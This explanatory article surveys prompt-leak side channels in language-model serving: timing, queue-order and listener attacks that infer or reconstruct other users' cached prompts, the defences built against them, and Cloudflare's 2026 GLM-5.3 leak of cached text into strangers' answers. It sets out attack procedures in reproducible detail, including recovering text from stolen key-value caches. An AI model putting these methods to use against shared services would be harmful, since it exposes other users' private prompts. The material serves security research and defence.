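Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can't link an input to a person. It might establish that someone had asked about a 33-year-old man with a certain illness, but not who asked. A form that includes a name or an account number would remove that protection.

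### Reading the order of the answers

In *I Know What You Asked* (NDSS 2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe PROMPTPEEK, an attack that doesn't need precise timing measurements. It exploits SGLang's scheduler, which serves requests with the longest cached prefix first when more are waiting than the server can process at once. A correct guess matches one more token than a wrong one, so its answer comes back earlier. The attacker sends filler requests before and after the guesses, and can tell from the order of the answers whether a guess has moved up the queue.

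The team tested the attack on a local SGLang server with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100 chip. The table shows the results for an attacker who knew nothing about the prompt and for one who knew the template but not what the user had put into it.

| Type of prompt | Nothing known: recovered in full | Guesses per token | Template known: input recovered in full | Guesses per token |
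|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank templates (180) | 31% | 212 | 94% | 132 |
| Role descriptions (153) | 78% | 126 | 99% | 68 |
| Instructions (1,000) | 90% | 172 | 99.7% | 50 |

In a third scenario, the attacker knew the user's input and the model's answer and tried to recover the template, which is similar to stealing a system prompt. This took only 18 to 59 guesses per token, because templates consist largely of common words and the answer can reveal some of the rarer ones.

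Wu and colleagues report average success rates of 95%, 99% and 98% for the three scenarios. These are higher than some of the figures in the table because they include prompts that the attack recovered only in part. Their request counts are too low because they sent each guess alone in those experiments, without the filler requests that the attack's design calls for. The design requires more filler requests than the server's maximum batch of 16 both before and after each guess, which adds at least 34 requests per guess. In one example, the attack needed 60 guesses to find the sex, age, weight and height that a user had entered into a fitness template. With filler, the total would be about 2,100 requests. That is still a small load, because each request asks for a single token of output.

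The number of guesses per token also varied widely around these averages. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, while a few took thousands. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses when the attacker had no background knowledge and 24 when they had some. Names and other specific words are the hardest to guess, and they are often the most useful to an attacker.

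Conditions favoured the attacker in two ways. The attacker generated guesses with the same model that was under attack, and only one other user was sending prompts in the cost experiments. In a separate test with more users, the attack recovered nearly whole prompts with up to about 200 users. With more than that, the other users' prompts filled the memory and displaced the target prompt too soon. Each simulated user sent 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request per second. A commercial service has far more traffic, though it may also have far more room for stored prompts.

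All three attacks on prefix caches detect hits from the time or order in which answers arrive, not from the content of those answers. A service can therefore be stateless in content and still reveal a prompt. (Both of the 2024 papers also attack semantic caches, which come up later with other stores of finished answers.)

### Extraction from commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu and colleagues argue that Song and colleagues' extraction attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* was unlikely to threaten real users. The attack ran locally, without network delays, and relied on knowing the distribution of the prompts. It also required clearing the cache between measurements and, by Gu and colleagues' count, more than 200 measurements per token (the revised version of Song and colleagues' paper gives 111). Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts from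 commercial APIs but failed because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. They leave open whether extraction would be easier if the attacker knew a prompt's template and had to recover only the personal details filled into it.

Their failure is unsurprising because one token saves so little time. In Addagada's experiment, a hit on a 2,119-token prefix saved 117 milliseconds, or about 0.055 milliseconds per token. Response times over the internet vary by many milliseconds, which is enough to hide the time saved by one token but not by a long document. The signal weakens as the shared text gets shorter. A hit took 22% as long as a miss at 2,119 tokens and 37% as long at 1,447.

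Song and colleagues' successful attack on a commercial API accordingly used long documents. They built an application that summarized documents with DeepSeek's model and sent every user's documents through one DeepSeek account. The attacker, an ordinary user of the application, had a list of 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and tried to determine which ones another user had submitted. The attack had an accuracy of 89%, apparently meaning the share of submitted documents that it recognized, and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. The Stanford audit had failed to detect DeepSeek's cache by timing, possibly because its prompts were shorter, at 5,000 tokens.

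This experiment tested membership, meaning whether the other user had submitted a given document, so it doesn't resolve the objections to extraction. Its success rate also depends on the share of listed documents that the other user had submitted, which was half in the experiment. If the share were one in a hundred, only about 15% of the apparent hits would be real.

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues reported extracting a small amount of text from a commercial service. The attack went through a gateway with shared credentials and relied on the count of cached tokens instead of the delay. On one route, they recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had sent from a second account. To make sure they weren't detecting their own guesses, they compared the results with those from a history containing only the guesses, then repeated the procedure without a victim.

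The experiment shows that extraction can work on a real service, but the recovered text carried only 16 bits of information, equivalent to a choice among four options at each position. A single token picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits. On other routes, coarse token counts, changing machines, rate limits or cost can prevent extraction. Sun and colleagues rightly don't regard these obstacles as security controls, because a provider could remove any of them to improve its service without noticing that it had made an attack easier.

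### The effect of other traffic

Other people's requests make timing less reliable. In September 2026, Abu Bakar measured the size of this effect in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*. The experiments ran on a live vLLM server with an 8-billion-parameter model while real users continued to use it. Abu Bakar added artificial traffic from "workers", programs that keep sending requests.

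The effect size is the difference between the average delays for misses and hits, divided by their typical spread. It fell from 0.78 with no workers to 0.21 with two workers generating steady competing traffic. Four or eight workers caused no further detectable drop.

A separate experiment measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen cache hit is faster than a randomly chosen miss, which is 0.5 at chance. AUROC was 0.650 without added traffic and 0.531 when artificial requests ran for about 61% of the measurement time, but it rose to 0.574 when they ran almost constantly. This may be because intermittent traffic slows only one measurement in a pair while constant traffic slows both, but the experiment couldn't confirm this.

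Repeating the measurements helped only to a limited extent. Abu Bakar calculated that a majority vote over nine pairs of measurements would be right 89.5% of the time without added traffic and 56.2% near 61% overlap. Even 89.5% is far too low to recover long prompts, since 99% accuracy per token gives only a 37% chance of recovering 100 tokens.

The effect size also dropped on a vLLM server spread over two machines. Two pilot tests with SGLang, the engine that both Song and colleagues and Wu and colleagues attacked, were inconclusive. SGLang shared its hardware with the live vLLM service, so even its "quiet" condition was busy. It is still unknown whether traffic weakens the signal as much on SGLang.

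Abu Bakar warns operators against treating traffic as a defence, because an attacker can wait for a quiet hour. Traffic also does not obscure an exact token count, although it may push the target out of the cache sooner.

### Which prompts are exposed

The attacker first has to share a cache with the victim. Large providers now keep each organization's cache separate, so the attacker and victim are usually two users of the same chatbot, two employees of one company, or two customers of a gateway. Sun and colleagues found cache hits between unrelated accounts for 12 of the 28 models they tested on the gateway OpenRouter, and those 12 carried about a third of the token volume.

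In a shared cache, templates with a few predictable blanks are the most exposed, because the attacker knows most of the text and has a short list of candidates for the rest. Long documents that several people have are exposed to membership tests, which need only one or a few probes each. Such a document may itself be secret, as in Addagada's example of code assistants, whose prompts begin with a company's private source code. An outsider can't reproduce that code, but a former employee or a supplier may have a copy.

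AI agents' prompts also begin with long stretches of text that an attacker can know in advance. Sun and colleagues examined 17 publicly available prompts from the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each contains between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that anyone can reproduce, enough to meet the minimum length caches commonly require. The user's private request comes after this text, so an attacker knows where to start guessing.

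Original free text is much safer, because few people's questions are predictable enough to guess word for word. On a server that matches only whole blocks, the attacker would also have to guess an entire block at once. A random password is impractical to guess for the same reason. A random session number protects only the text after it, since no guess can match beyond that point, so it protects the most when placed at the start of the prompt.

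The other party to the law firm's supply contract has the full text and, with access to the same cache, could find out that somebody was asking an AI about it. The firm's question would be far harder to recover, because it comes after the contract and is in the lawyer's own words.

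## Whether a shared cache can hide its hits

Giving every customer a separate cache would stop all these attacks, but the server would have to process the same text again for each customer. Several research groups have therefore tried to keep the cache shared and make its hits harmless or invisible. Work from November 2026 shows a hit is harder to hide than these groups assumed, because it also speeds up other requests.

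### Separate caches by salting

Separate caches don't need separate machines. A request to vLLM can include a cache salt, which the engine adds to the hash of the first block:

$$h_1=H(\text{salt},\ \text{block}_1)$$

Since the later hashes build on this one, the salt changes every block's cache key, and identical prompts share entries only if their salts also match. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vLLM project introduced the option after a timing leak in its shared cache, registered as CVE-2025-46570, was disclosed.

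The salt has to be something an attacker can't supply. In KVGov, Addagada's proposed defence, the server computes the salt from the account's identity and a secret key, which adds little more than a microsecond per request.

Salting reduces performance when users with different salts send the same text. Suppose a legal app puts the same 3,000 tokens of instructions before every question and salts each user separately. The server then processes those instructions again for every new user and stores a copy for each, at about 393 MB per copy on Llama 3.1 8B. According to vLLM's documentation, salting provides this protection "without compromising performance". That is true of the hashing, and of the law firm's contract if the whole firm has one salt, since hardly anyone else sends that text.

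Measurements of how much separate caches delay the first token vary widely. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that they increased the time to first token by 2.3 to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3 to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) measured an increase of 44 to 46% on a 14-billion-parameter model. *CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a worst case of 14 times the delay for a 10,000-token prompt.

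Much of this variation comes from differences in how much text users share. Chu and colleagues examined three collections of prompts and found that reuse between different users was 9%, 25% and 63%. A service that puts a long standard text before every question has much more to lose by salting than one whose users all write their own prompts from scratch.

### Defences that keep some sharing

Chu and colleagues' own system, SafeKV, shares only blocks it classifies as harmless. Every new block starts private to the user who created it. In the background, simple rules check for patterns such as email addresses, a small language model checks for less obvious personal details, and a large model decides the uncertain cases. Blocks that pass become available to all users. If a shared block is later reused in a burst that looks like probing, SafeKV makes it private again. Compared with separate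 caches, SafeKV reduced the overhead in time to first token by up to 40.58% and increased throughput by up to 2.66 times.

CachePrune, from a team that includes several of the PROMPTPEEK researchers, makes the same distinction token by token. It leaves out the tokens that a privacy detector marks as sensitive and shares the segments between them. In a collection of search questions with retrieved passages, users had written 8.8% of the text, and the detector marked 0.2% of it as sensitive. CachePrune could reuse up to 94.57% of tokens, which made the first token arrive up to 4.5 times sooner than without sharing. When Wu and colleagues tried to infer the hidden details from the text around them, they recovered 2.2% exactly and 6.4% in meaning.

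This finer sharing also affects the answers. The keys and values of a segment that follows someone's name depend on that name, so they aren't exactly right in another prompt. CachePrune limits the error by checking which segments it can safely reuse. Wu and colleagues report negligible changes in answer quality, but a hit now alters the calculation by more than rounding, so a service that uses CachePrune isn't stateless in content even in theory.

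Addagada proposes a simpler division, adding the salt where users' prompts begin to differ instead of at the first block. Everyone then shares the standard opening, and everything after it is private. Addagada estimates that this keeps 93% of the time saved by full sharing for a 2,000-token opening followed by 119 private tokens, and 63% for a 1,500-token opening. Addagada calculated these figures from the earlier measurements without testing a working system, and vLLM doesn't yet let operators choose where the salt goes.

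CacheSolidarity records who created each cache entry and detects when someone else reuses it, without examining the text. Suppose Ann's request to a support chatbot fills three blocks: the instructions, a standard form and Ann's name. Ben's request matches the first two blocks and then differs, so CacheSolidarity flags the second block. Other users can still reuse the cache up to the flag, but not Ann's entries beyond it. An attacker who now tries names in the third block gets a miss for "Ann" as well as for every wrong name.

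Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with separate caches. They also prove that an attacker can learn nothing about other users' entries from hits and misses, with two exceptions. The first block has no earlier block to flag, and the first outsider to match an unflagged entry still gets a hit. In four collections of prompts, between 0.01% and 1.35% of prompts had personal details in the first block, and an attacker could recover 3.24% on average on the first attempt.

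Those percentages are for an attacker who has to guess the text, but the other party to the law firm's contract already has it. If the contract comes at the start of the prompt, the first cache hit shows that someone has submitted it, and CacheSolidarity allows that first hit.

Mirage keeps the cache shared but delays some answers to hide hits. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive opening. At the default setting, the first continuation is answered at normal speed. If the user tries a second soon afterwards, Mirage delays every answer to that user's requests with the same opening, so that a hit arrives no sooner than a slow miss (roughly the 97th percentile of recent misses). It delays the whole stream of tokens by the same amount, because if it delayed only the first token, those held back behind it would arrive in a telltale burst.

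This defence cut the success rate of Song and colleagues' attack on a 14-billion-parameter model from 92.4% to 0.2%, and that of Zheng and colleagues' attack from 59.4% to 0.4%. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a legitimate first visitor waited 150 milliseconds and a prober waited 418 milliseconds. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that the first unpadded probe can reveal something. As with CacheSolidarity, an attacker with a complete document may need only one probe.

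After a cache hit, Mirage delays the answer but doesn't make the server repeat the work. The processor moves on to other customers' requests, which is how Mirage sustains about 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches under heavy load. Those requests also finish earlier than they would have after a miss.

### Where the saved time goes

In *Where the Savings Go*, Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao of Johns Hopkins University turn this effect into an attack. They find that a hit shortens the wait of every request queued behind it by the full machine time it saves.

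Serving engines work in steps. In each step, vLLM takes requests in order of arrival until it reaches a token budget, runs them through the model together and releases the results. If more work is waiting, it starts the next step immediately. A cache hit leaves fewer tokens to process, so the requests behind it move forward in the queue.

Suppose the budget is 1,000 tokens. An attacker sends a 400-token probe that begins with 100 tokens of the text in question, followed by three "listener" requests, A, B and C. The listeners contain 700, 1,000 and 1,000 tokens of random text, so they never hit the cache, and each asks for one token of output.

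| Step | If the 100 tokens are in the cache | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 of the probe, all 700 of A | 400 of the probe, 600 of A |
| 2 | all 1,000 of B | last 100 of A, 900 of B |
| 3 | all 1,000 of C | last 100 of B, 900 of C |
| 4 | nothing left | last 100 of C |

The hit saves only a tenth of a step's work, but A, B and C each finish one step earlier. C gains less time than the others because its extra step is short. The attacker can ignore the probe's own answer and watch when the listeners finish.

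Sun and Xiao confirmed this on a vLLM server with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one Nvidia L40S chip. With no other traffic, a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. When they sized the listeners to fill whole steps, as in the table, a hit on just 16 tokens made seven of eight listeners finish 156 to 162 milliseconds earlier.

The measure of success is the attacker's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of giving that answer when it isn't. For the best possible decision rule, this equals the total variation distance $\delta$. In the 16-token experiment, the advantage was 0.987 using the listeners and only 0.07 using the probe's own delay.

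The Stanford audit had suggested delaying hits until they look like misses. Sun and Xiao tested the ideal case of this defense, assuming that the probe's own response revealed nothing. The listeners still detected hits with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on both vLLM and SGLang.

### Why other traffic doesn't drown the signal

Abu Bakar found that with competing requests, ordinary timing measurements detected cache hits at close to chance accuracy. Sun and Xiao found the same when measuring the probe's own delay. On a server running at a quarter to half of its capacity, a hit on 1,024 tokens changed the median delay by 1 to 16 milliseconds, while individual delays varied by 43 to 91 milliseconds.

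For busy servers they therefore used a longer burst, with listeners both before and after the probe, and counted steps instead of milliseconds. Listeners that finish in the same step receive their answers together, so the attacker can see which ones shared a step. Each listener is 176 tokens long, and vLLM's budget on this chip is 2,048 tokens per step, so between 11 and 12 listeners fit into each step. If the probe's 1,024 tokens aren't in the cache, they take the place of about six listeners, and the next group ends that many listeners earlier.

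A long queue delays the whole burst but doesn't change the grouping. Other customers' answers in progress take up one token each per step, around 50 out of 2,048, and the listeners ahead of the probe show how much room remains. The main disturbance is a new request that arrives in the middle of the burst. For requests arriving at random at a rate $\lambda$, the chance that none does so within a time $w$ is

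$$e^{-\lambda w}$$

The attacker needs about a tenth of a second to test for a 1,024-token text. At 2.27 other requests per second, half of this server's capacity, none arrives during the test about 80% of the time. Many of the requests that do arrive don't interfere, because only requests of certain lengths can be mistaken for the text.

To simulate other customers' requests, Sun and Xiao replayed a public record of real traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. With this traffic using up to half of the server's capacity, one probe detected cached texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98, enough to be right 99% of the time if half the texts are in the cache. The first version of their burst was much less reliable for 256-token texts. They corrected its design, reran it and then repeated the experiment with every setting fixed, which makes it unlikely that they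 had tuned the attack to one set of data.

There was one false alarm in 782 trials. Using the upper 95% confidence limit on that rate, Sun and Xiao calculate that a positive answer is right at least 62% of the time when one candidate in a hundred is in the cache, but that this minimum falls to 14% when one in a thousand is.

The attack also has technical limits:

- **Larger steps hide shorter texts.** On a newer chip with a default budget of 8,192 tokens, the advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45.
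- **The probe has to reach the right machine.** With four servers that took requests in turn, one probe for a 1,024-token text gave an advantage of 0.02 to 0.11. Sending a copy to each server raised it to between 0.34 and 0.41.
- **The victim's text has to stay in the cache.** At three quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mostly because the server had already deleted the text.

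The attack tests only for membership, and Sun and Xiao didn't try it on any commercial service, where the step size, number of machines and routing are generally unknown. Their results are strong evidence about open engines in their default configurations, and a reason for concern about other systems.

### How the published defences hold up

Random delays are a poor way to hide cache hits. In Addagada's simulation, where a hit took 5 milliseconds and a miss 50, random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds cut PROMPTPEEK's success to below 1%, but the same noise left Sun and Xiao's listeners with an advantage above 0.98 at up to half load. Each response gets its own random delay, while a hit shifts all the listeners' response times in the same direction, so averaging over the listeners removes most of the noise. To bring the advantage down to 0.1 on an idle server, the average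 delay had to be between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response, or 9 to 16 times the shift that the hit caused. That is too much delay to add to protect a saving of a fraction of a second.

SafeKV and CachePrune prevent hits on the text they keep private, but attackers can still detect hits on any text these systems share, including documents that are harmless in themselves. In one experiment, a question-answering program looked up passages from 48 Wikipedia articles and put them into its prompts. The attacker knew when the victim asked a question and had four candidate passages. The attacker correctly identified the first passage retrieved in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% at half load, compared with 25% by guessing. Identifying the passage revealed something about the victim's private question, even though the passage itself was public.

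CacheSolidarity allows the first hit between two users, and the listeners detected it with an advantage of about 0.98. Its flags also leaked information, because a flag marks where one user's text diverged from another's and determines how much of a later probe can hit. Sun and Xiao observed where reuse stopped and inferred what the victim had sent, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. They had first fixed a bug in the published code that left old flags on recycled blocks.

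CacheSolidarity also has a component that turns its protection off when heavy load makes hits and misses look alike. Sun and Xiao couldn't test it because the public code doesn't include it. But it estimates the risk from the delay of the hit request itself, and their experiments show that listeners can still reveal whether a request hit the cache when that delay doesn't.

The attack should work against Mirage, which appeared in the same month, though nobody has yet tried it. Mirage delays requests that begin with the protected text, so it would not normally delay listeners made of random text. It is also designed to give those listeners the machine time that a hit saves.

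These defences remain useful against attackers who reconstruct a prompt piece by piece, because such attackers need many probes. Mirage in particular made the known attacks fail almost completely. An operator that can't keep separate caches is better off with Mirage than with no defence, as long as it doesn't promise that nobody can test whether a known document is cached.

### Why the benefit is also a leak

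Sun and Xiao also prove a limit that applies to any defence, including ones nobody has invented yet. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest advantage the defence leaves to an attacker who tests whether one particular account has sent a certain text. Suppose $k$ other accounts have sent that text, and a customer called Dana now sends it too. Let $u$ be any measure of the service Dana receives, such as the waiting time up to a timeout, and let $R$ be the width of its range. Then

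$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[u\mid k\text{ others sent the text}]-\mathbb{E}[u\mid \text{none did}]\,\bigr|\le R\,k\,\varepsilon$$

With a one-second range and $\varepsilon=0.01$, if one other account has sent a text, Dana's average wait for that text can be at most 10 milliseconds shorter. If ten others have sent it, the limit is 100 milliseconds. At $\varepsilon=0$, her average wait is no shorter, however many others have sent it.

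The proof treats Dana as the potential attacker. It starts with the world in which $k$ other accounts have sent the text, and replaces one account's copy with random text of the same length. This changes the distribution of what Dana observes by at most $\varepsilon$, because Dana could use a larger change to detect that account's copy, and the defence would then leak more than $\varepsilon$. The proof then replaces the remaining copies one at a time. After $k$ replacements, the total change is at most $k\varepsilon$, and no other account has sent the text, so Dana can't benefit from another account's copy. Since the waiting time is part of what Dana observes, its average can change by at most $k\varepsilon$ times its range.

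Anything Dana gains from someone else's text must show up in something Dana can observe, and anything Dana can observe can serve as a signal. This argument doesn't depend on steps, listeners or any particular engine.

The theorem assumes that Dana stays within the provider's rate limits. It remains unknown whether a provider could reserve the benefit for customers with higher limits while hiding it from the rest. The theorem also assumes that the other accounts' answers have fixed lengths and that their later requests don't depend on the content of those answers, since otherwise the lengths or requests could reveal the text even without a cache. Sun and Xiao exclude mixture-of-experts models, a common design that sends different tokens through different parts of the network, because its speed depends on the content. Finally, $\varepsilon$ is a worst case over all possible traffic, including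 an idle server, so a defence that leaks only at quiet times still counts as leaking.

The limit is loose when $k$ is large. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a hundred other senders, it allows a gain of the full second. This suggests sharing a text only after many accounts have sent it, with the required number chosen at random and kept secret. An attacker with a single probe then has an advantage of about one divided by the number of possible thresholds. But an attacker with enough accounts can send the text from all of them until the cache shares it. If the attacker knows when to look, they can then use listeners to detect the victim's own hit.

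A shared cache can hide its hits completely if customers give up the speedup from one another's cached text. In Sun and Xiao's construction, the server runs a simulated copy of its scheduler that treats every hit on another customer's text as a miss. The real engine skips the cached work but holds each answer until the simulated release time. Customers see exactly what they would see with separate caches, while the provider's machines sit idle for the time saved and use less electricity.

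This works for a single server with precise timers and software that makes each answer independent of the rest of the batch. The provider must also know how long the skipped work would have taken. It can only estimate this, so it has to allow extra time in every step that might contain a hit. With an accurate table of step durations, the allowance was only 0.13 to 0.77% of a full step. But chips run faster after a rest, and that alone was enough to reveal hits. In a small test that allowed an extra 2%, the advantage was still 0.55. At 5% it disappeared in one run, but a repetition with different calibration found leaks at nominal allowances of up to 7%.

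### Where to draw the boundary

Sun and Xiao advise providers that need isolation to salt by trust domain, a group of people who don't mind one another learning what they have sent. For the law firm, that may be the whole firm, or a single team if the firm acts for clients with opposing interests. A provider sees only accounts, so the chatbot company or gateway in between has to pass on a separate key for each group. If a provider shares across groups, Sun and Xiao want it to offer this as an explicit choice and state what it leaks.

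Recomputing text that is the same for everyone slows a service down, which is the argument for selective sharing. But the theorem limits only what customers gain from text that other customers wrote. An operator can load its own standard instructions into the cache at startup and keep them there permanently. Whether a request hits them then doesn't depend on who used the service before, so sharing them reveals nothing about other users. Addagada's idea of adding the salt after the standard opening would work well here. Services where long instructions come first would recover much of the lost speed without having to guess which words are sensitive.

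The evidence favours salting for documents that users upload or that a program retrieves for them, even when the documents are public, because their presence in the cache depends on what someone asked. A sensitivity detector can recognize an account number, but it can't detect that a contract is sensitive because the other side would like to find out who is reading it.

Even when each customer has a separate salt, response times still depend on past conversations, because customers can hit cache entries from their own earlier ones. vLLM accepts a different salt with every request, so an operator could use a new random salt for each conversation and keep it until the conversation ends. Later turns would still be fast, and only the start of each new conversation would need prefill again.

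## The 2026 Cloudflare leak of cached prompts into other customers' answers

Separate caches and salts control which requests can reuse a stored prefix. They don't clear numbers that stay in memory after the server has finished with them, and in 2026 such numbers got into customers' answers.

The internet company Cloudflare hosts open-weight models on a service called Workers AI. Between August 27 and September 9, 2026, one of those models, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, gave 155 answers containing text from other customers' requests. Unlike the timing attacks, in which an attacker had to work to learn anything, this leak showed the text itself to strangers who had done nothing to obtain it. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), published on October 26, traced the leak to a mismatch in the company's own configuration, which had triggered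 a bug in SGLang.

### What happened to an over-long prompt

Cloudflare runs prefill and decode on separate groups of machines for efficiency. After prefill, the prompt's KV cache moves to a decode machine by RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. The decode machine reserves space for the cache in pages, fixed-size blocks of memory that each hold the keys and values of a fixed number of tokens.

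Memory is the main difficulty in serving large models with long prompts, as Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* explains for the GLM series. When Cloudflare introduced GLM-5.2 in June, it limited the prompt and answer together to 262,144 tokens, a quarter of what the model could handle (*Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI*, 2026). For GLM-5.3 it allowed the full 1,048,576 tokens, but the memory pool on the prefill machines had room for only 681,280, or 65% of the new limit.

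Cloudflare knew about this gap before the launch. As Cornelißen explains in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), the company expected SGLang to reject any prompt that didn't fit and return an error. SGLang did reject such prompts, but they went through anyway.

Suppose a customer sends 700,000 tokens of source code and asks the model to find a bug, and suppose each page holds 64 tokens.

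1. The decode machine reserves 10,938 pages for the prompt.
2. On the prefill side, SGLang finds that the prompt is too long, marks the request as rejected and replaces the prompt with a one-token placeholder.
3. A later check should now stop the request. It looks only at whether the request has finished, not at whether SGLang has rejected it, so the request continues.
4. The prefill machine processes the placeholder and writes a single page.
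5. The decode machine reads all 10,938 pages as if they were the customer's prompt. The other 10,937 still hold keys and values from earlier requests.

The customer then received a fluent answer based on other people's material. The answer was fluent because the leftover keys and values were valid, but they came from a different text, and a model has access to the prompt only through these numbers. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) quotes Cloudflare describing the leaked text as "data from other customers' requests made to the same model shortly before theirs".

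All 155 answers were to prompts of more than 681,280 tokens, or roughly half a million English words. Few people send prompts that long, which helps explain why there were so few such answers even though the fault lasted almost two weeks. Cloudflare said that the affected requests looked like ordinary work with long texts and that it found no evidence that anyone had deliberately exploited the fault.

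### Why the old pages were still full

When a request ends, an inference engine usually adds the request's pages to a list of free ones without erasing them. The next request to get those pages writes over them. Cornelißen describes this as normal practice, done for speed. It is harmless as long as every request writes to a page before reading it, but the SGLang bug let requests read pages before writing to them.

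If the pages had been erased, the same bug at Cloudflare would have produced nonsense instead of another customer's text. Erasing them would probably take little time. The cache for the law firm's 5,000-token request takes up 655 MB on Llama 3.1 8B, and an Nvidia A100 chip, which can write about 2 TB per second, could fill that space with zeros in a third of a millisecond. The chip already has to read the same cache about 300 times to generate a 300-token answer. The programming is likely to be harder, because the engine would have to erase thousands of scattered pages at the right moment without holding up other requests.

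Disks pose the same problem. In September 2026, a month before the GLM-5.3 post, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed an unrelated flaw in Containers, its service for running customers' programs. Researchers at the company Accomplish had found that the flaw could expose data that earlier workloads had left on disk.

The protections discussed so far would not have prevented the GLM-5.3 leak. A cache salt stops a request from finding another customer's entry, but the decode machine read the pages it had reserved without looking for an entry. Turning off the prefix cache wouldn't have been enough either, because every request needs a KV cache while it runs and leaves one behind when it ends. The lifetimes that providers advertise cover only how long a later prompt can hit an entry. On an engine that only marks pages as free, the entry's numbers may remain in memory for some time after that.

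### From keys and values back to text

Providers point out that they store keys and values, not the customer's words. For anyone who has the model's weights, the difference is slight.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the first layer computes the value of a token $t$ from that token alone:

$$v=W_V\,e(t)$$

Here $e(t)$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the layer, and $W_V$ is a table of weights. Neither the surrounding text nor the token's position affects the result. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so someone with the weights can compute every possible value in advance and store them all in a table of about 263 MB. They can then read a leaked cache by looking up the token for each first-layer value.

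The later layers are harder to read because they mix in earlier tokens, but someone reading the cache can recover the tokens in order. Once they know the first ten, they run the model on those ten plus each candidate for the eleventh and keep the candidate whose keys and values match. The extraction attacks on shared caches use the same token-by-token search, but here the comparison is exact rather than based on a noisy delay, and it requires no requests to the service.

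Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested such methods in *Shadow in the Cache*. Their "collision attack" is the search just described. Their "inversion attack" solves the model's equations backwards to recover the input from the keys and values, which works only for models whose weights allow it. In the "injection attack", they appended an instruction to a stolen cache, such as a request to repeat what came before, and had the model write out the text.

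Cloudflare's servers did something very similar by accident. The decode machine took keys and values from other people's prompts and generated text from them. The recipients didn't need the model's weights or any knowledge of how attention works, because the model turned the keys and values back into words.

Luo and colleagues also propose a defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles the stored numbers with secret matrices. The principle is easiest to see with just one secret matrix $M$ that has an inverse. The server stores $k'=Mk$ instead of the key $k$, and changes each query to match:

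$$q'=(M^{-1})^{\top}q,\qquad q'\cdot k'=q^{\top}M^{-1}Mk=q\cdot k$$

Comparing the query and key gives the same score as before, so the model's answers stay the same apart from rounding. Someone who steals $k'$ without knowing $M$ can no longer look it up in a table. An attacker who saw the scrambled form of enough text they knew could solve for a single fixed matrix, so the full scheme is more elaborate. Luo and colleagues report that all three attacks recovered only random noise when the scheme was used, with almost no loss of accuracy and little extra computation.

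This protects a cache copied from storage or intercepted on the network. It does much less against an intruder who controls the running server, as one did at NEAR AI in November 2026, because the server needs the secret to use the cache. It would have helped at Cloudflare only if each customer or request had its own secret. With one secret for the whole service, the decode machine would have unscrambled other customers' pages too.

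### Why the launch tests missed it

Before launching GLM-5.3, Cloudflare tested whether requests returned the right status codes and how well the output streamed, but not whether the answers were correct. A web server normally reports a refused request with an error code, but these requests returned 200, the code for success. They may also have looked unusually fast, since prefill on one token takes almost no time.

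On July 6, 2026, 52 days before GLM-5.3 launched, another SGLang user publicly reported on the project's website that the decode machine produced garbage after prefill had aborted a request. Cornelißen identifies this as the same bug. The user described it as an output quality problem, and nobody seems to have recognized it as a leak at the time.

That is an easy mistake to make with a language model, because models also invent text. hCaptcha's *Verifying Security Issues in Generative AI APIs* (2026) describes an attempt to check whether Google's Gemini service was leaking prompts between users, and explains that some invented outputs will look exactly like a security flaw. A customer who receives part of an unfamiliar contract usually can't tell whether the contract exists, and the only person who could recognize it, the one who sent it, never sees the answer.

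A tester can get around this by using two accounts, as the Stanford researchers did. The tester sends prompts full of long random strings from one account, then sends prompts of many different lengths from the other and searches the answers for those strings. A model has practically no chance of producing the same 40 random letters by coincidence, so even one match would prove a leak.

Query length matters in such a test because noninterference has to hold for every possible query, and the Cloudflare bug affected only queries above 681,280 tokens. A tester could have run millions of ordinary prompts without finding anything. Above that length, the service was not stateless even in content. The total variation distance $\delta$ could come close to 1, because an answer that quotes a stranger's private report is almost impossible unless the stranger has sent that report to the service. The rounding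 differences found in experiments with prefix caches also make content depend on history, but they only change the wording.

### Report, repair and disclosure

Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic found the leak and reported it late on September 8 through Cloudflare's bug-bounty programme. The next day Cloudflare declared an incident and reproduced the leak within 25 minutes. It made the model private at 14:00 UTC, more than 14 hours after the report, and reopened it at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched engine.

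The prefill pool now holds about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the maximum prompt length. Cloudflare changed SGLang to reject over-long prompts before any data moves between machines, and now compares the pool's size with the context limit before each launch. Either the larger pool or the earlier rejection would have prevented the 155 answers. Having both is sensible because the pool's size can change when an operator switches to another weight format or spreads the model over a different number of chips.

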